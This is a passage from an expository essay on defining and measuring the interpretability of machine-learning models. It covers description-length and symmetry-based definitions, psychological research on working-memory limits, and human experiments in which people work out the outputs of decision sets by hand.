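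"Behaviour" here has to include what the numbers stand for. "Savings of at least 50,000" and "debts of at least 50,000" are the same function on numbers but need different labels. Tull and colleagues handle this by letting the meaning depend on the wire. The shorter definition by Gauderis and colleagues does not include this dependence, so whoever sets up the model would have to treat savings and debts as different types of quantity.

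A vague label can still pass. Gauderis and colleagues point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They therefore add a stronger condition, compositional faithfulness, which requires that someone who has only the label be able to reconstruct the function to within a tolerance ε.

distance(imp(f), function reconstructed from the label of f) ≤ ε, for every box f.

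The label "savings of at least 50,000" passes with no error. "A question about savings" fails because a reader can't recover the threshold from it, and "Decides on loans" fails for the single-box network for the same reason. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. She may count only errors on cases that occur naturally, or also include errors that appear when she interferes with the model.

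According to Gauderis and colleagues, this condition guarantees that the explanation also matches the behaviour of the whole model, since correct parts combine into a correct whole. That is true if ε is zero, but if ε is positive, small errors can grow as they pass through later boxes. For example, if the description of one box is off by 0.01 and each of the next nine boxes doubles its input, the final output is off by 5.12.

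An explanation can also be faithful but unusable. A label that lists every decision of the single-box network allows a perfect reconstruction, much as Zadrozny's tables recovered every old meaning. To exclude such a label, a definition must include some measure of an explanation's complexity.

### Counting bits

Gauderis and colleagues measure complexity by description length. They borrow the minimum description length principle from statistics, which recommends the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. They treat the model's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis, so the bits for the data are those needed to correct the explanation until it matches the behaviour exactly. Since the investigator has the model itself and no measurement noise, she can first fix how much error she will accept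 and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

The length of an explanation in human terms depends on the person, so Gauderis and colleagues replace it with a sum they call the compositional description length:

representation cost = bits for the wiring diagram + bits for the function of each distinct box

interpretation cost = bits for translating those functions into human terms

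compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

In a short summary for a workshop on computational creativity, Gauderis and colleagues call the representation cost objective and the interpretation cost subjective. A computer can calculate the representation cost once someone has chosen a code.

Their own example is a linear model with 64 inputs that classifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. As a single box, the model takes 2,096 bits. A version with three boxes, in which the colour box receives its own inputs and some numbers meant for the animal box, takes 1,824. Removing that unneeded connection saves one wire and eight weights, reducing the total to 1,744 bits. The colour and animal boxes are then independent of each other, so a person can study either one alone.

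### An illustration with six inputs

A hypothetical bank records six yes/no facts about each applicant. There are 64 possible combinations, so a table that gives "approve" or "refuse" for each takes 64 bits.

Suppose the table follows a pattern in which the bank approves applicants who have a job and a permanent contract, or savings and a home, or a guarantor and a clean credit record. This rule is an OR of three two-input ANDs. The table for AND has four rows, so it takes 4 bits, which we count once because all three pairs use the same table. The table for a three-input OR has eight rows and takes 8 bits. The six facts can go into the six input positions in 720 ways, and specifying one of these takes log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. The total is about 21.5 bits, a third of what the full table takes, if we ignore the bits needed to state the diagram's shape.

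Few functions can be shortened like this. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) ways to fill in the bank's table, and descriptions of this form cover fewer than three million of them.

The shape of the diagram also affects the number of bits. The patterned version has four boxes and ten wires, while the full table is one box with seven wires. If each box or wire takes 16 bits, as in the animal example, and those bits also cover the positions of the inputs, the patterned version takes 236 bits and the table only 192. In a model this small, the constants determine the direction of the inequality, though Gauderis and colleagues remark that the direction matters more than the specific constants. The constants matter much less in larger models. With 20 facts in ten pairs, the table takes over a million bits, and the patterned version takes about 1,700, including its wiring.

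Gauderis and colleagues describe this as a tension between the complexity of the components and the complexity of the wiring. For example, the bank could replace the three-input OR with two two-input ORs. The tables would take 4 fewer bits, but the extra box and wire would add 32. They warn that if a diagram becomes exponentially large, the person can't feasibly combine all the interactions. Unlike Tull and colleagues, they count size against an explanation.

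The representation cost does not depend on the person reading the diagram. Replacing AND with "exactly one of the two" leaves the cost unchanged, since every two-input table has four rows. But it would be strange to grant a loan because an applicant has savings or a home, but not both, and people would probably find that policy harder to reason about. This added difficulty belongs in the interpretation cost and cannot be calculated from the tables.

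### What Gauderis and colleagues prove

Their first result is that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the compositional description length. The proof is short. One can describe the explanation by describing the model's behaviour and then the translation into human terms, and one can describe the behaviour by describing the boxes and their wiring.

The second result, the parsimony criterion, concerns what Gauderis and colleagues call a compressive refinement, a rearrangement of the diagram that keeps the overall function and does not raise the representation cost. The refined model has an equal or smaller compositional description length if and only if the reduction in representation cost is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. The proof only moves terms from one side of an inequality to the other. Applying the criterion requires knowing the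 interpretation cost, and they offer no way to measure it in people.

They suggest choosing a code in which a shorter representation never has a higher interpretation cost, and prove that every compressive refinement then satisfies the criterion. But to choose such a code, a researcher would already have to know which representations people find easy to interpret.

An exact refinement leaves the model's overall behaviour unchanged, so if the translation into human terms also stays the same, the explanation of the whole model does not change either. The refinement shortens only the route to that explanation through the parts. This is arguably the right thing to shorten for the composition criterion, because a person has to follow that route.

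None of this shows that compression will produce parts that people understand. For that, Gauderis and colleagues appeal to the "weak principle of explanatory optimism", Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that, roughly, humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its implicit knowledge is not too complex. Gauderis and colleagues stress that their formal results do not assume the conjecture. Their practical recommendation does depend on it, or on evidence that could replace it, because people might otherwise not understand the regularities that shorten a model's description. They cite several studies in which compressed models were easier to interpret. This gives the recommendation some support, but it suggests only that compressed models are often interpretable.

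They answer the worry about large diagrams with a theorem from Danhofer and colleagues. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken into parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows polynomially with the size of the problem, not exponentially. But the number can still be large. If it grows as the square of the number of inputs, a model with 1,000 inputs has a million parts. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the parts to be meaningful, since it covers every efficient computer program, including programs nobody can understand.

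### Four symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) instead defines interpretability relative to a particular user. Under its definition, a model is interpretable to that user if it satisfies four conditions, called symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

Inference equivariance requires the prediction a person works out in her own terms to match the model's translated output, as in the earlier example of the labelled table. Information invariance requires a compressed version of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output, which leaves far fewer cases to check. A single pixel's brightness, for example, is unnecessary for telling cats from dogs.

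Concept-closure invariance requires the translation to preserve meaning. Translating "black" into French as "noir" does this, because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. Structural invariance also requires the model to belong to a class that the person can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is probably 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This model is interpretable to a researcher who can reason about both weighted sums and functions with a bend in them, but not to a student who can think only in weighted sums, because none of the student's mental models match it.

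Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", as the example of the clerk with the lettered cards illustrates. Their definition also differs from that of Tull and colleagues in how it treats size. A tree with a million questions would be interpretable only to someone who can reason about trees that large, and presumably nobody can.

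They attribute to Murphy the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task to have a universal mathematical definition. They reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to a user. This is a fair reply, but they assume that the kinds of model a person can reason about are "given", and mention linearity, sparsity and monotonicity as possible features. Somebody would have to study the person to find out which of these features she needs and how large a model she can manage.

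Gauderis and colleagues object that such strict conditions are hard to apply to trained networks, and they prefer a continuous scale. They also claim that their own principles yield counterparts to all four symmetries. The counterpart to structural invariance, which they derive from the separation of syntax and semantics, is the weakest match, because separating a model's wiring from its functions does not ensure that a person can reason about either.

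### How an unrestricted translation can fit any account

All these definitions rely on a translation between the model's numbers and human terms. The translation may be so powerful that an interpretation reveals nothing about the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this problem for causal abstraction, a common way to test explanations of neural networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a map that links the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables. She then changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change inside the network. If the outputs keep matching, she accepts the algorithm as a correct account of the network.

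The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between a network and an algorithm to be linear, but most researchers allow only linear maps, which compute each variable as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any such limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, a suitable map exists between any neural network and any algorithm. Finding an unrestricted map therefore provides no evidence about what the network is doing.

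A simplified case, again invented, gives an idea of how this can happen. Suppose one layer of a loan network holds a different pattern of numbers for each of the 64 kinds of applicant. A map can be a list with 64 lines that assigns a value to each pattern. With one list, the layer seems to store whether the applicant has both savings and a home. With another, the same layer seems to store whether she has a job and a permanent contract. The network may use neither fact, because whoever wrote the list has worked out the answers in advance. (The theorem also covers changes to the variables, which this case leaves out.)

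Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, their conclusions depend on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. If they also allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Description length partly solves this problem. In the simplified case, each 64-line list takes 64 bits to describe, and these should count towards the interpretation's length. But the length of a map's description depends on the code, so a researcher who picks a code is already assuming something about which maps are simple. Gauderis and colleagues start from the network and search for simple ways to divide it up, instead of starting from an explanation and searching for a match. Someone must still put the parts they find into human terms, which leaves the same freedom in choosing a map.

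### Unmeasured people

Neither Tull and colleagues nor Gauderis and colleagues report measurements of human understanding. They apply their definitions to familiar models and prove what follows from the definitions. It remains untested whether people derive a model's behaviour more successfully when it has a complete interpretation or a lower compositional description length. A researcher could test the effect of description length by giving people two versions of the same function, one with a shorter description than the other, and asking general questions about each.

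A more basic reason to doubt that bits track human difficulty is that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. This makes them a poor model of people, because a rule can be short and still take a long time to apply. "Approve if the application number is prime" is one line, but checking a 12-digit number by dividing it by every prime up to its square root can take over 78,000 divisions. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a newer measure called epiplexity, designed for observers with limited computing power, and in their summary they raise the possibility that what counts as interpretable depends on the observer's capacity.

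Description length as it stands therefore fits the in-principle reading of the composition criterion much better than the in-practice one. It counts the bits needed to state the parts and the wiring, but not the work of combining them or the number of intermediate results a person must remember while doing so. A person working through a long chain of boxes needs to remember only the latest result, but may have to remember ten results if ten boxes all feed into an eleventh.

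## What psychology has found about the limits of working memory

Under the in-practice reading of the composition criterion, a person can use only the working memory she actually has. The best-known finding about working memory is that people can hold about seven things in mind. Seven is probably too high, and a model's reader rarely has to hold all its parts in mind at once, so the research does not support a limit of seven parts for an interpretable model.

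### Miller's seven

The figure of about seven items comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which compared three kinds of task. *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) describes them. In the first, a person hears one tone at a time and says which of several learned categories it belongs to. People can use only about five to nine categories effectively. In the second, a person repeats a random list of digits, letters or words in order, and most adults manage about seven. In the third, a person glances at a few objects, such as beans on a table, and says how many there are without counting. Miller put this limit at about seven as well, though later studies put it at three or four.

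Miller suspected that the agreement between these limits was a coincidence, and they are very different when measured in bits. Placing a tone in one of seven equally likely categories takes about 2.8 bits. A list of seven random digits contains about 23 bits, and a list of seven random letters about 33. Since people remember roughly as many letters as digits, the limit on their memory for lists can't be a fixed number of bits.

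Miller proposed that the limit applies to chunks, groups of items that a person stores as one unit. The letters FBICIAUSA are nine items to someone who sees no pattern, but three chunks to someone who recognises FBI, CIA and USA. Description length is an imperfect measure of what a reader must remember, because the number of chunks in a description depends on what the reader already knows.

In 2000 Miller told Cowan that he already knew in 1954 of a memory task on which people could recall only about four items. He suspected that people usually reached seven by combining the beginning of the list, which they had rehearsed, with the end, which still echoed in their minds.

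### Cowan's four

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan argued that the underlying limit is about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. To measure it, a researcher has to know what the chunks are and stop people from forming larger ones. Researchers can show too many items too briefly for anyone to group or rehearse them, or have participants repeat a single word while they see the list, which prevents them from rehearsing it.

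Cowan also looked for sudden changes in performance. For example, people become slower and less accurate at judging the number of objects once there are more than about four. The last kind of evidence was indirect and included people's tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about four. The main reason to believe in a general limit is that such different methods gave similar results. Cowan acknowledged several rival views, including that memories fade with time instead of competing for space, and that each task has its own limit.

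### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. On one view, working memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one item. On the other, it is a resource that people can spread over any number of items, but each item gets less as the number grows.

Frankland, Webb and colleagues describe a standard experiment in *No Coincidence, George*. Coloured squares appear on a screen and disappear. After a delay the display returns, and the participant says whether the square in a particular place has changed colour. Performance drops steeply when there are more than four or five squares. On the slot view, the participant has stored nothing about some squares and has to guess, while on the resource view she may have stored something about every square, but too imprecisely to tell red from orange.

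Cowan wrote in 2015 that the field was still arguing about whether working memory holds a fixed number of items or divides a limited resource among them. If it holds a fixed number, someone trying to remember the thresholds in a loan model might forget one completely. If it divides a resource, she might remember them all roughly and mistake 50,000 for 60,000. Both views predict that she does worse with more thresholds. But on the resource view there need not be a particular number of items at which her memory runs out, which is a reason not to include a four-item limit in a definition of interpretability.

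Frankland and colleagues suggest that the limit is so tight because of how people combine features. In their account, people represent a red square on the left by combining a code for "red" with a code for "left". They can reuse these codes for combinations they have never seen, but the codes interfere with one another when several objects are in mind. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence for it is a mathematical argument and a simulated neural network. If it is right, the ability to recombine parts that lets people understand new sentences also limits how many objects they can keep in mind.

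### Storing items and relating them

People can remember several items but forget how they go together. Klaus Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on one randomly chosen word from each list. They made more errors on longer lists, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list. They remembered the words but had lost track of where each one belonged. Someone reading a loan model might similarly remember that it contains the numbers 50,000 and 30 but forget which is the savings threshold and which is the age limit.

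Reasoning requires a person to relate items as well as store them. In *Relational knowledge*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure the complexity of a relation by the number of things it connects. "Bob is taller than Tom" connects two. To combine it with "Tom is taller than Peter" and infer that Bob is taller than Peter, a person has to put all three in order, which is harder than understanding either statement alone. Halford and colleagues think that people can process at most one relation among four things at a time. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

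Cowan and Halford both arrived at a limit of four, which may not be a coincidence. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that the two limits are related, with Cowan's applying to the items a person keeps active and Halford's to the relationships between those items.

### How many variables people can interpret together

Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 10 points above frozen, and fresh carrot cake 30 points above frozen. The effect of freshness is 20 points larger for carrot cake, which is a two-way interaction. If the difference between the two effects is 20 points for iced cakes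 but only 5 for plain ones, the interaction is three-way.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data used in the study. They saw bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and chose the version of a written description that matched each chart. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars, a four-way one 16 and a five-way one 32.

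Adding variables ordinarily also gives people more to read. To separate the two, Halford's team compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that together had the same number of bars and about the same amount of text. They did the same with one four-way interaction and a pair of three-way interactions.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford's team concluded that people can handle about four variables at most. Because the problems were carefully matched, this is good evidence that relating variables is hard in itself. The exact number is less certain, because it comes from 30 people and one kind of task, and even a well-written sentence describing a five-way interaction is awkward. But the participants were experienced, so most readers of a loan model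 would probably not do better.

The University of Queensland (2005) reported that the participants' confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex. It warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task, leave something out and make the wrong decision. A loan officer, for example, might remember that savings help but forget the cases in which they don't.

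The limit applies only to variables that a person has to consider together. Considering them in sequence avoids the limit, though the extra steps take time. In the experiment in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, people took an average of 4.4 seconds on problems that related two variables, 7.2 seconds with three and 9.8 seconds with four. Problems with one step took 5.9 seconds and those with two took 8.4, so an extra step added about as much time as an extra variable.

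### The length of a rule

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman studied whether people find a category harder to learn when the shortest rule for it is longer. The rules use only "and", "or" and "not", and a rule's length is the number of conditions in it, counting repeats. For example, "A and B, or A and not B" has four conditions, but it is equivalent to "A", which has one. "A and B, or not A and not B" also has four, and it cannot be shortened.

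The loan tree fits into Feldman's scheme because it uses three yes/no facts and leads to refusal for three of the eight possible combinations. Only three types of rule pick out three combinations of eight, if rules count as the same type when they differ only by swapping the facts or reversing their answers. The table gives a lending policy for each type.

| Whom the bank refuses | Length of the shortest rule |
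|---|---|
| People with no job who lack savings or a home (the loan tree) | 3 |
| People with neither a job nor savings, and people with a job and savings but no home | 5 |
| People with no job who have both savings and a home, or neither; and people with a job and a home but no savings | 8 |

Feldman showed participants pictures of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw every amoeba that belonged to a "species" and every one that did not. They then classified all the amoebas one at a time. Across six groups totaling 215 people, he tested all 41 types of rule with three or four features and two to four members in the smaller category.

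People classified the amoebas less accurately as the shortest rule became longer. They did better when the smaller category was labelled as the species. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy between the rules. Feldman attributed the rest to unknown strategies and other influences. The effect of the labels suggests that people might learn the loan policy more easily as a rule about the three combinations the bank refuses than about the five it accepts, though both versions have three conditions.

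These results give some support to description length as a measure of human difficulty. In the previous section, the rules "both" and "exactly one of the two" were equally complex to represent. Feldman's measure gives them lengths of two and four, which matches the order of difficulty in earlier experiments. But this difference depends on his choice of code. If the code had a single symbol for "exactly one of", each rule would have a length of two.

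Nick Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's finding important but noted that it came from a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories, so the finding extends at least somewhat further. The "cognitive window", a proposed limit on how complex a machine's rule can be and still help people, draws on a similar idea.

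Feldman's participants had to find the rule from examples, but the reader of a model already has the rule and must work out what follows from it. This is a larger gap in the evidence for the composition criterion, because a short rule can be hard to apply, as the earlier example of prime application numbers showed.

### A sentence that people can't work out

Readers can fail to understand a sentence even when they know its words and grammar. Fodor and Lepore's sentence about dogs is one example, and another can be built from "the rat died". English allows a clause after a noun to identify it, so "the rat the cat bit died" is also a sentence. Using the same rule again to identify the cat gives "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Most people can't work this out on first reading, although they use the rule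 all the time.

"The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" describes the same events and is easy to understand, even though it is two words longer. Each verb comes right after its subject or the word "that". In the nested version, the reader sees three nouns before any verb and then has to match the verbs to them in reverse order. Three nouns are within Cowan's limit, so the difficulty seems to come more from relating the words than from storing them.

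In *Relational processing and working memory capacity in comprehension of relative clause sentences*, Andrews, Birney and Halford treat understanding a sentence as processing the relations between its nouns and verbs, with a load that grows as those relations become more complex. Other researchers think people have a separate memory for grammar. If so, nested sentences and Halford's bar charts might be difficult for different reasons.

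In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, her use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Memory and attention affect performance. On this account, English speakers have the competence to understand the sentence about the rat, but their performance fails. The account is supported by the fact that people can usually work the sentence out with a pencil, by marking "the dog chased" first and then "the cat bit".

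The in-principle and in-practice readings of the composition criterion resemble claims about competence and performance, respectively. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work out even a sentence with a thousand nested clauses. The comparison is imperfect because competence is knowledge that a speaker already has, while the reader of a model may be seeing its parts for the first time. Chomsky also had good reason to set memory aside, since he wanted to describe what speakers know. Someone choosing a model for a bank has less reason to do so, because applicants will depend on how well the loan officers perform.

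### Why seven is not a limit on the size of a model

A full decision tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions, but a loan officer goes through only ten of them, one after another, for any one applicant. She needs to remember only which question she has reached, because the earlier answers no longer matter once she has followed the right branch. A linear model with 30 inputs requires 30 multiplications, but she can add each product to a running total and then forget the product. If she has the model in front of her, either task requires her to hold less in memory at any one time than repeating a telephone number does.

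Suppose another bank looks at five yes/no facts and approves anyone for whom an odd number of them are true. Deciding a case is even easier, since the officer just counts. But the effect of savings is hard to describe, because they turn a refusal into an approval for half of applicants and an approval into a refusal for the other half. Knowing only four of the facts reveals nothing about the decision. This rule can at least be summarized as "an odd number", but an irregular rule with five facts may have no summary much shorter than a list of its 32 decisions. A person trying to understand it would face the sort of problem that Halford's participants could not solve.

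Following one decision through a model puts different demands on memory than understanding the whole model. It can therefore be harder to understand a five-variable rule than to follow one decision through a tree with 1,023 questions.

The difference is large even for the tree itself. Suppose the officer wants to describe everyone the tree approves, and works upwards from the bottom as in the earlier loan example. She describes the applicants one branch approves, remembers that description while she works on the neighbouring branch, and then combines the two. In a full tree with ten levels, she can have to hold nine finished descriptions in memory while she works on a tenth, which is more than twice Cowan's limit.

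The shape of the tree matters as well as its size. Every question in the three-question loan tree leads directly to an outcome on at least one side, so someone reading it needs to keep only one running description in mind. The same would be true of a chain of a thousand questions, though the description could become very long. Nested sentences differ from unnested ones in a similar way, because they leave the reader with more unfinished parts to remember.

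A linear model is easier to grasp in that each input adds the same amount to the score whatever the others are, so a person can learn about the 30 inputs one at a time. But if the bank uses a cut-off to turn the score into a decision, an input's effect on the decision can depend on the others. In the earlier scoring version of the loan rule (two points for a job, one each for savings and a home, and approval at two), savings change the decision only for a homeowner without a job.

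### Chunks, paper and software

One way people get around these limits is to fit more information into each chunk, although the number of chunks they can hold stays the same. *The Keyhole Effect* (Mohan Reddy, 2026) gives the example of a chess master, who sees a few known configurations on the board where a beginner sees 32 pieces. A loan officer who has used the same tree for years might likewise treat a whole branch as one familiar type of applicant.

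Chunking also hides the relationships between the things it combines. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads her speed from a dial has to think about one number instead of three. But the dial doesn't show how her speed would change if the same journey took longer. To work that out, she has to think about distance and time again. Similarly, many lenders use the ratio of an applicant's debt to her income. A loan officer can treat this ratio as a single fact, but must consider debt and income separately to tell the applicant how much debt to repay. An expert who has memorised what a branch does may also be unable to say what would happen if one of its questions changed.

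Paper and screens relieve memory more directly. Reddy measures overload as the number of items a task needs, minus the number visible, minus the four or so a person can hold, with a minimum of zero. A task with eight items and only one visible has an overload of three, and making four visible reduces it to zero. Reddy offers these figures as illustrations that still need testing. By this formula, writing down the nine waiting descriptions from the ten-level tree would remove the overload.

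However, the formula counts only items, not the relations between them. Halford's participants could see the data in charts, but they still failed to interpret it when five variables interacted. Paper might have helped them break the task into steps, since anyone can calculate a five-way interaction from 32 bars with 31 subtractions of two numbers each. But a person may calculate the number correctly and still not know what it implies about the cakes described in the charts.

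Software can do even more, but whether the user still understands the model from its parts depends on the program. If the program displays one branch at a time or stores her notes, she still has to draw conclusions about the model herself. A program that reports "no applicant without a job can get a loan" gives her a useful fact that she has not derived and may not be able to check.

A criterion that mentions memory therefore seems to need to specify a person and her tools. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults, which is a considerable difference even within that group. The requirement in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people understand a model's parts without additional tools seems too strict for most purposes if it excludes paper. A doctor might have to apply a rule from memory in an emergency, but a loan officer can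 keep the model on her screen. It seems reasonable to allow her at least a visible copy of the model, a pencil and a realistic amount of time. The number of intermediate results would then matter less, and the number of variables she has to consider together would matter more.

### What memory tasks can show about reading models

Cowan's estimate of four comes from conditions quite unlike reading a model. He excluded experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can look again and refill their memory. He also excluded tasks in which people have to store intermediate results as well as the original items. Both exclusions make sense for measuring pure capacity, but people who read a model usually look back at it and produce intermediate results. Cowan expected limits involving several kinds of memory to matter more in everyday comprehension and problem-solving.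 His estimate therefore does not predict how many rules a person can understand.

Working memory scores don't reliably identify who will reason well. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a meta-analysis that estimated a correlation of 0.47 between working memory and reasoning, so differences in one account for about 22% of the differences in the other. Even the studies with the strongest correlations put this figure at no more than 50%. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure working memory, and that some studies used arithmetic in both the memory and reasoning tests. People who are good at arithmetic would do well on both, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

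Laboratory tasks are much better at isolating what makes a problem hard. Halford's team matched their charts so closely that they could attribute the extra errors to the interaction. This suggests that if two trees have the same number of questions, people will find it harder to say what the whole tree does for the one where each answer's effect depends on more of the other answers. But the participants had no personal stake in the charts, which were about cakes, whereas a loan officer knows her subject and can return to the model as often as she likes. Finding out how much that helps her requires experiments with actual models.

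## Experiments in which people work out a model's output by hand

Most experiments on how well people understand models give someone a model and an input and ask what the output will be. Researchers can mark each answer right or wrong without first defining understanding, and the task is almost exactly what Lipton meant by simulatability. The main studies, from 2011 to 2019, give fairly good evidence about what makes a small model slow to work through, but much weaker evidence about whether people can derive what a whole model does.

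### Hypotheses about what makes an explanation hard

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Many assumed in their papers that a model with fewer inputs is easier to understand, and then reported only the number of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have confirmed them, but they also accept proxies for early-stage methods and where such experiments would be unethical. The description lengths that Gauderis and colleagues propose would also benefit from being tested with people.

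They then listed properties of an explanation that might affect how well people can use it. They called its basic units "cognitive chunks", using the word more loosely than Miller did. A chunk might be a raw input, such as an applicant's savings, a typical example, or a combination that means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. The number of chunks may matter, though people may not be able to handle as many typical examples as raw inputs, because each example contains more information.

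Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested that organising chunks in levels could help. An explanation might define a new unit in terms of raw inputs and then use that unit, which limits how much a person must process at once. People may also find some interactions between chunks more natural than others. In the loan tree, savings never count against anybody, which is probably easier to grasp than a rule under which they sometimes do.

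The idea about levels resembles the composition criterion. Someone who works out that the lower half of the loan tree approves "homeowners with savings", and then uses only that phrase, is working in levels. If the idea is right, people should find a model easier to use when its intermediate concepts have names. Doshi-Velez, Kim and several Harvard colleagues tested this in two studies.

### Advising aliens

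*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) both used decision sets whose rules the researchers wrote by hand to resemble those a computer might learn. The rules came in two versions with the same logical structure. The recipe version described which foods an alien likes in various settings, and the medical version described which drugs suit an alien's symptoms. Because the rules were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they knew about food or medicine. Each question concerned a different alien, so nothing they learned about one would help with the next.

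The following example is from the second team's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), with the symbols replaced by ordinary English.

1. If the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, give it spices, or else vegetables together with grains.
2. If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, give it dairy or vegetables.

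If a grumpy alien is nodding in the sun, rule 1 applies and rule 2 does not, so spices are a good recommendation. Vegetables with grains would also be a good recommendation, but vegetables alone would not. The rules, the facts about the alien and a dictionary of the foods in each group (bagels, rice and pasta are grains) stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to memorise them.

Narayanan and colleagues asked only verification questions, in which participants see a recommendation and say whether it agrees with the rules. Lage and colleagues also asked simulation questions, in which participants work out the recommendation themselves, and counterfactual questions, in which one fact is altered and participants say whether this changes whether a given recommendation is correct. For example, rule 1 recommends spices for the grumpy, nodding alien. If the weather turns rainy, rule 2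 applies instead and spices are no longer correct, so the answer to the counterfactual question is yes.

Both teams made the decision sets more complex in several ways. They tested each way in a separate experiment, except that they varied the number of rules and the length of the outputs together.

| What the researchers varied | 2018 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
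| Terms in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| Number of intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| Times each relevant fact appears in the rules | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |

An intermediate concept here is a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. Sometimes the researchers gave it a name. In one question from the 2018 study, the first rule defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule used the word "windy". To check a recommendation for an alien that was coughing at the weekend, a participant had to work out that the alien was windy before applying the later rule. In other questions, the rules spelled out the whole combination each time instead of naming it.

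Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 participants and Lage and colleagues recruited 900, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over a single question, which left 452 and 367 participants respectively to analyse. The researchers told everyone that accuracy mattered most and speed came second.

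### What slowed people down

The table gives the estimated number of seconds that each addition cost, counting only correct answers.

| One more… | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| intermediate concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| repetition of the relevant facts | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

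Lage and colleagues conclude that new intermediate concepts slow people down the most, followed by extra length and then by repeated terms, whose effect was not statistically significant. Going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds in their study, while going from two rules to ten added about nine. They point out that existing methods for learning decision sets try to limit overlap between rules, and therefore repetition, and suggest that designers pay more attention to length and to how they introduce new concepts.

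I would put less weight on the gap between concepts and length than they do. In the earlier study, going from two rules to ten added 26 to 30 seconds, and going from one concept to five added 18 to 34, so in the medical version length cost more. In the 2019 study the effect of length also survived statistical correction in only one version. (The text names the recipe version, but the table of results points to the medical one.)

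The comparison between concepts and rules is also uneven. In both studies, the researchers made every concept necessary to the answer so that participants could not skip any, but participants could skim past most of the extra rules. The finding may therefore be that an extra step of reasoning takes longer than an extra line that turns out to be irrelevant, which is believable but is not specific to concepts.

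Extra complexity had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect, and they think this is because participants who were trying to be accurate took longer over harder questions. In pilot studies, people under time pressure made many more mistakes, so a loan officer with a queue of applicants might make more errors with a complicated model rather than take longer. In the medical version of the 2018 study, participants made more errors when there were more rules, but fewer when there were more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether some kinds of difficulty make people think more carefully.

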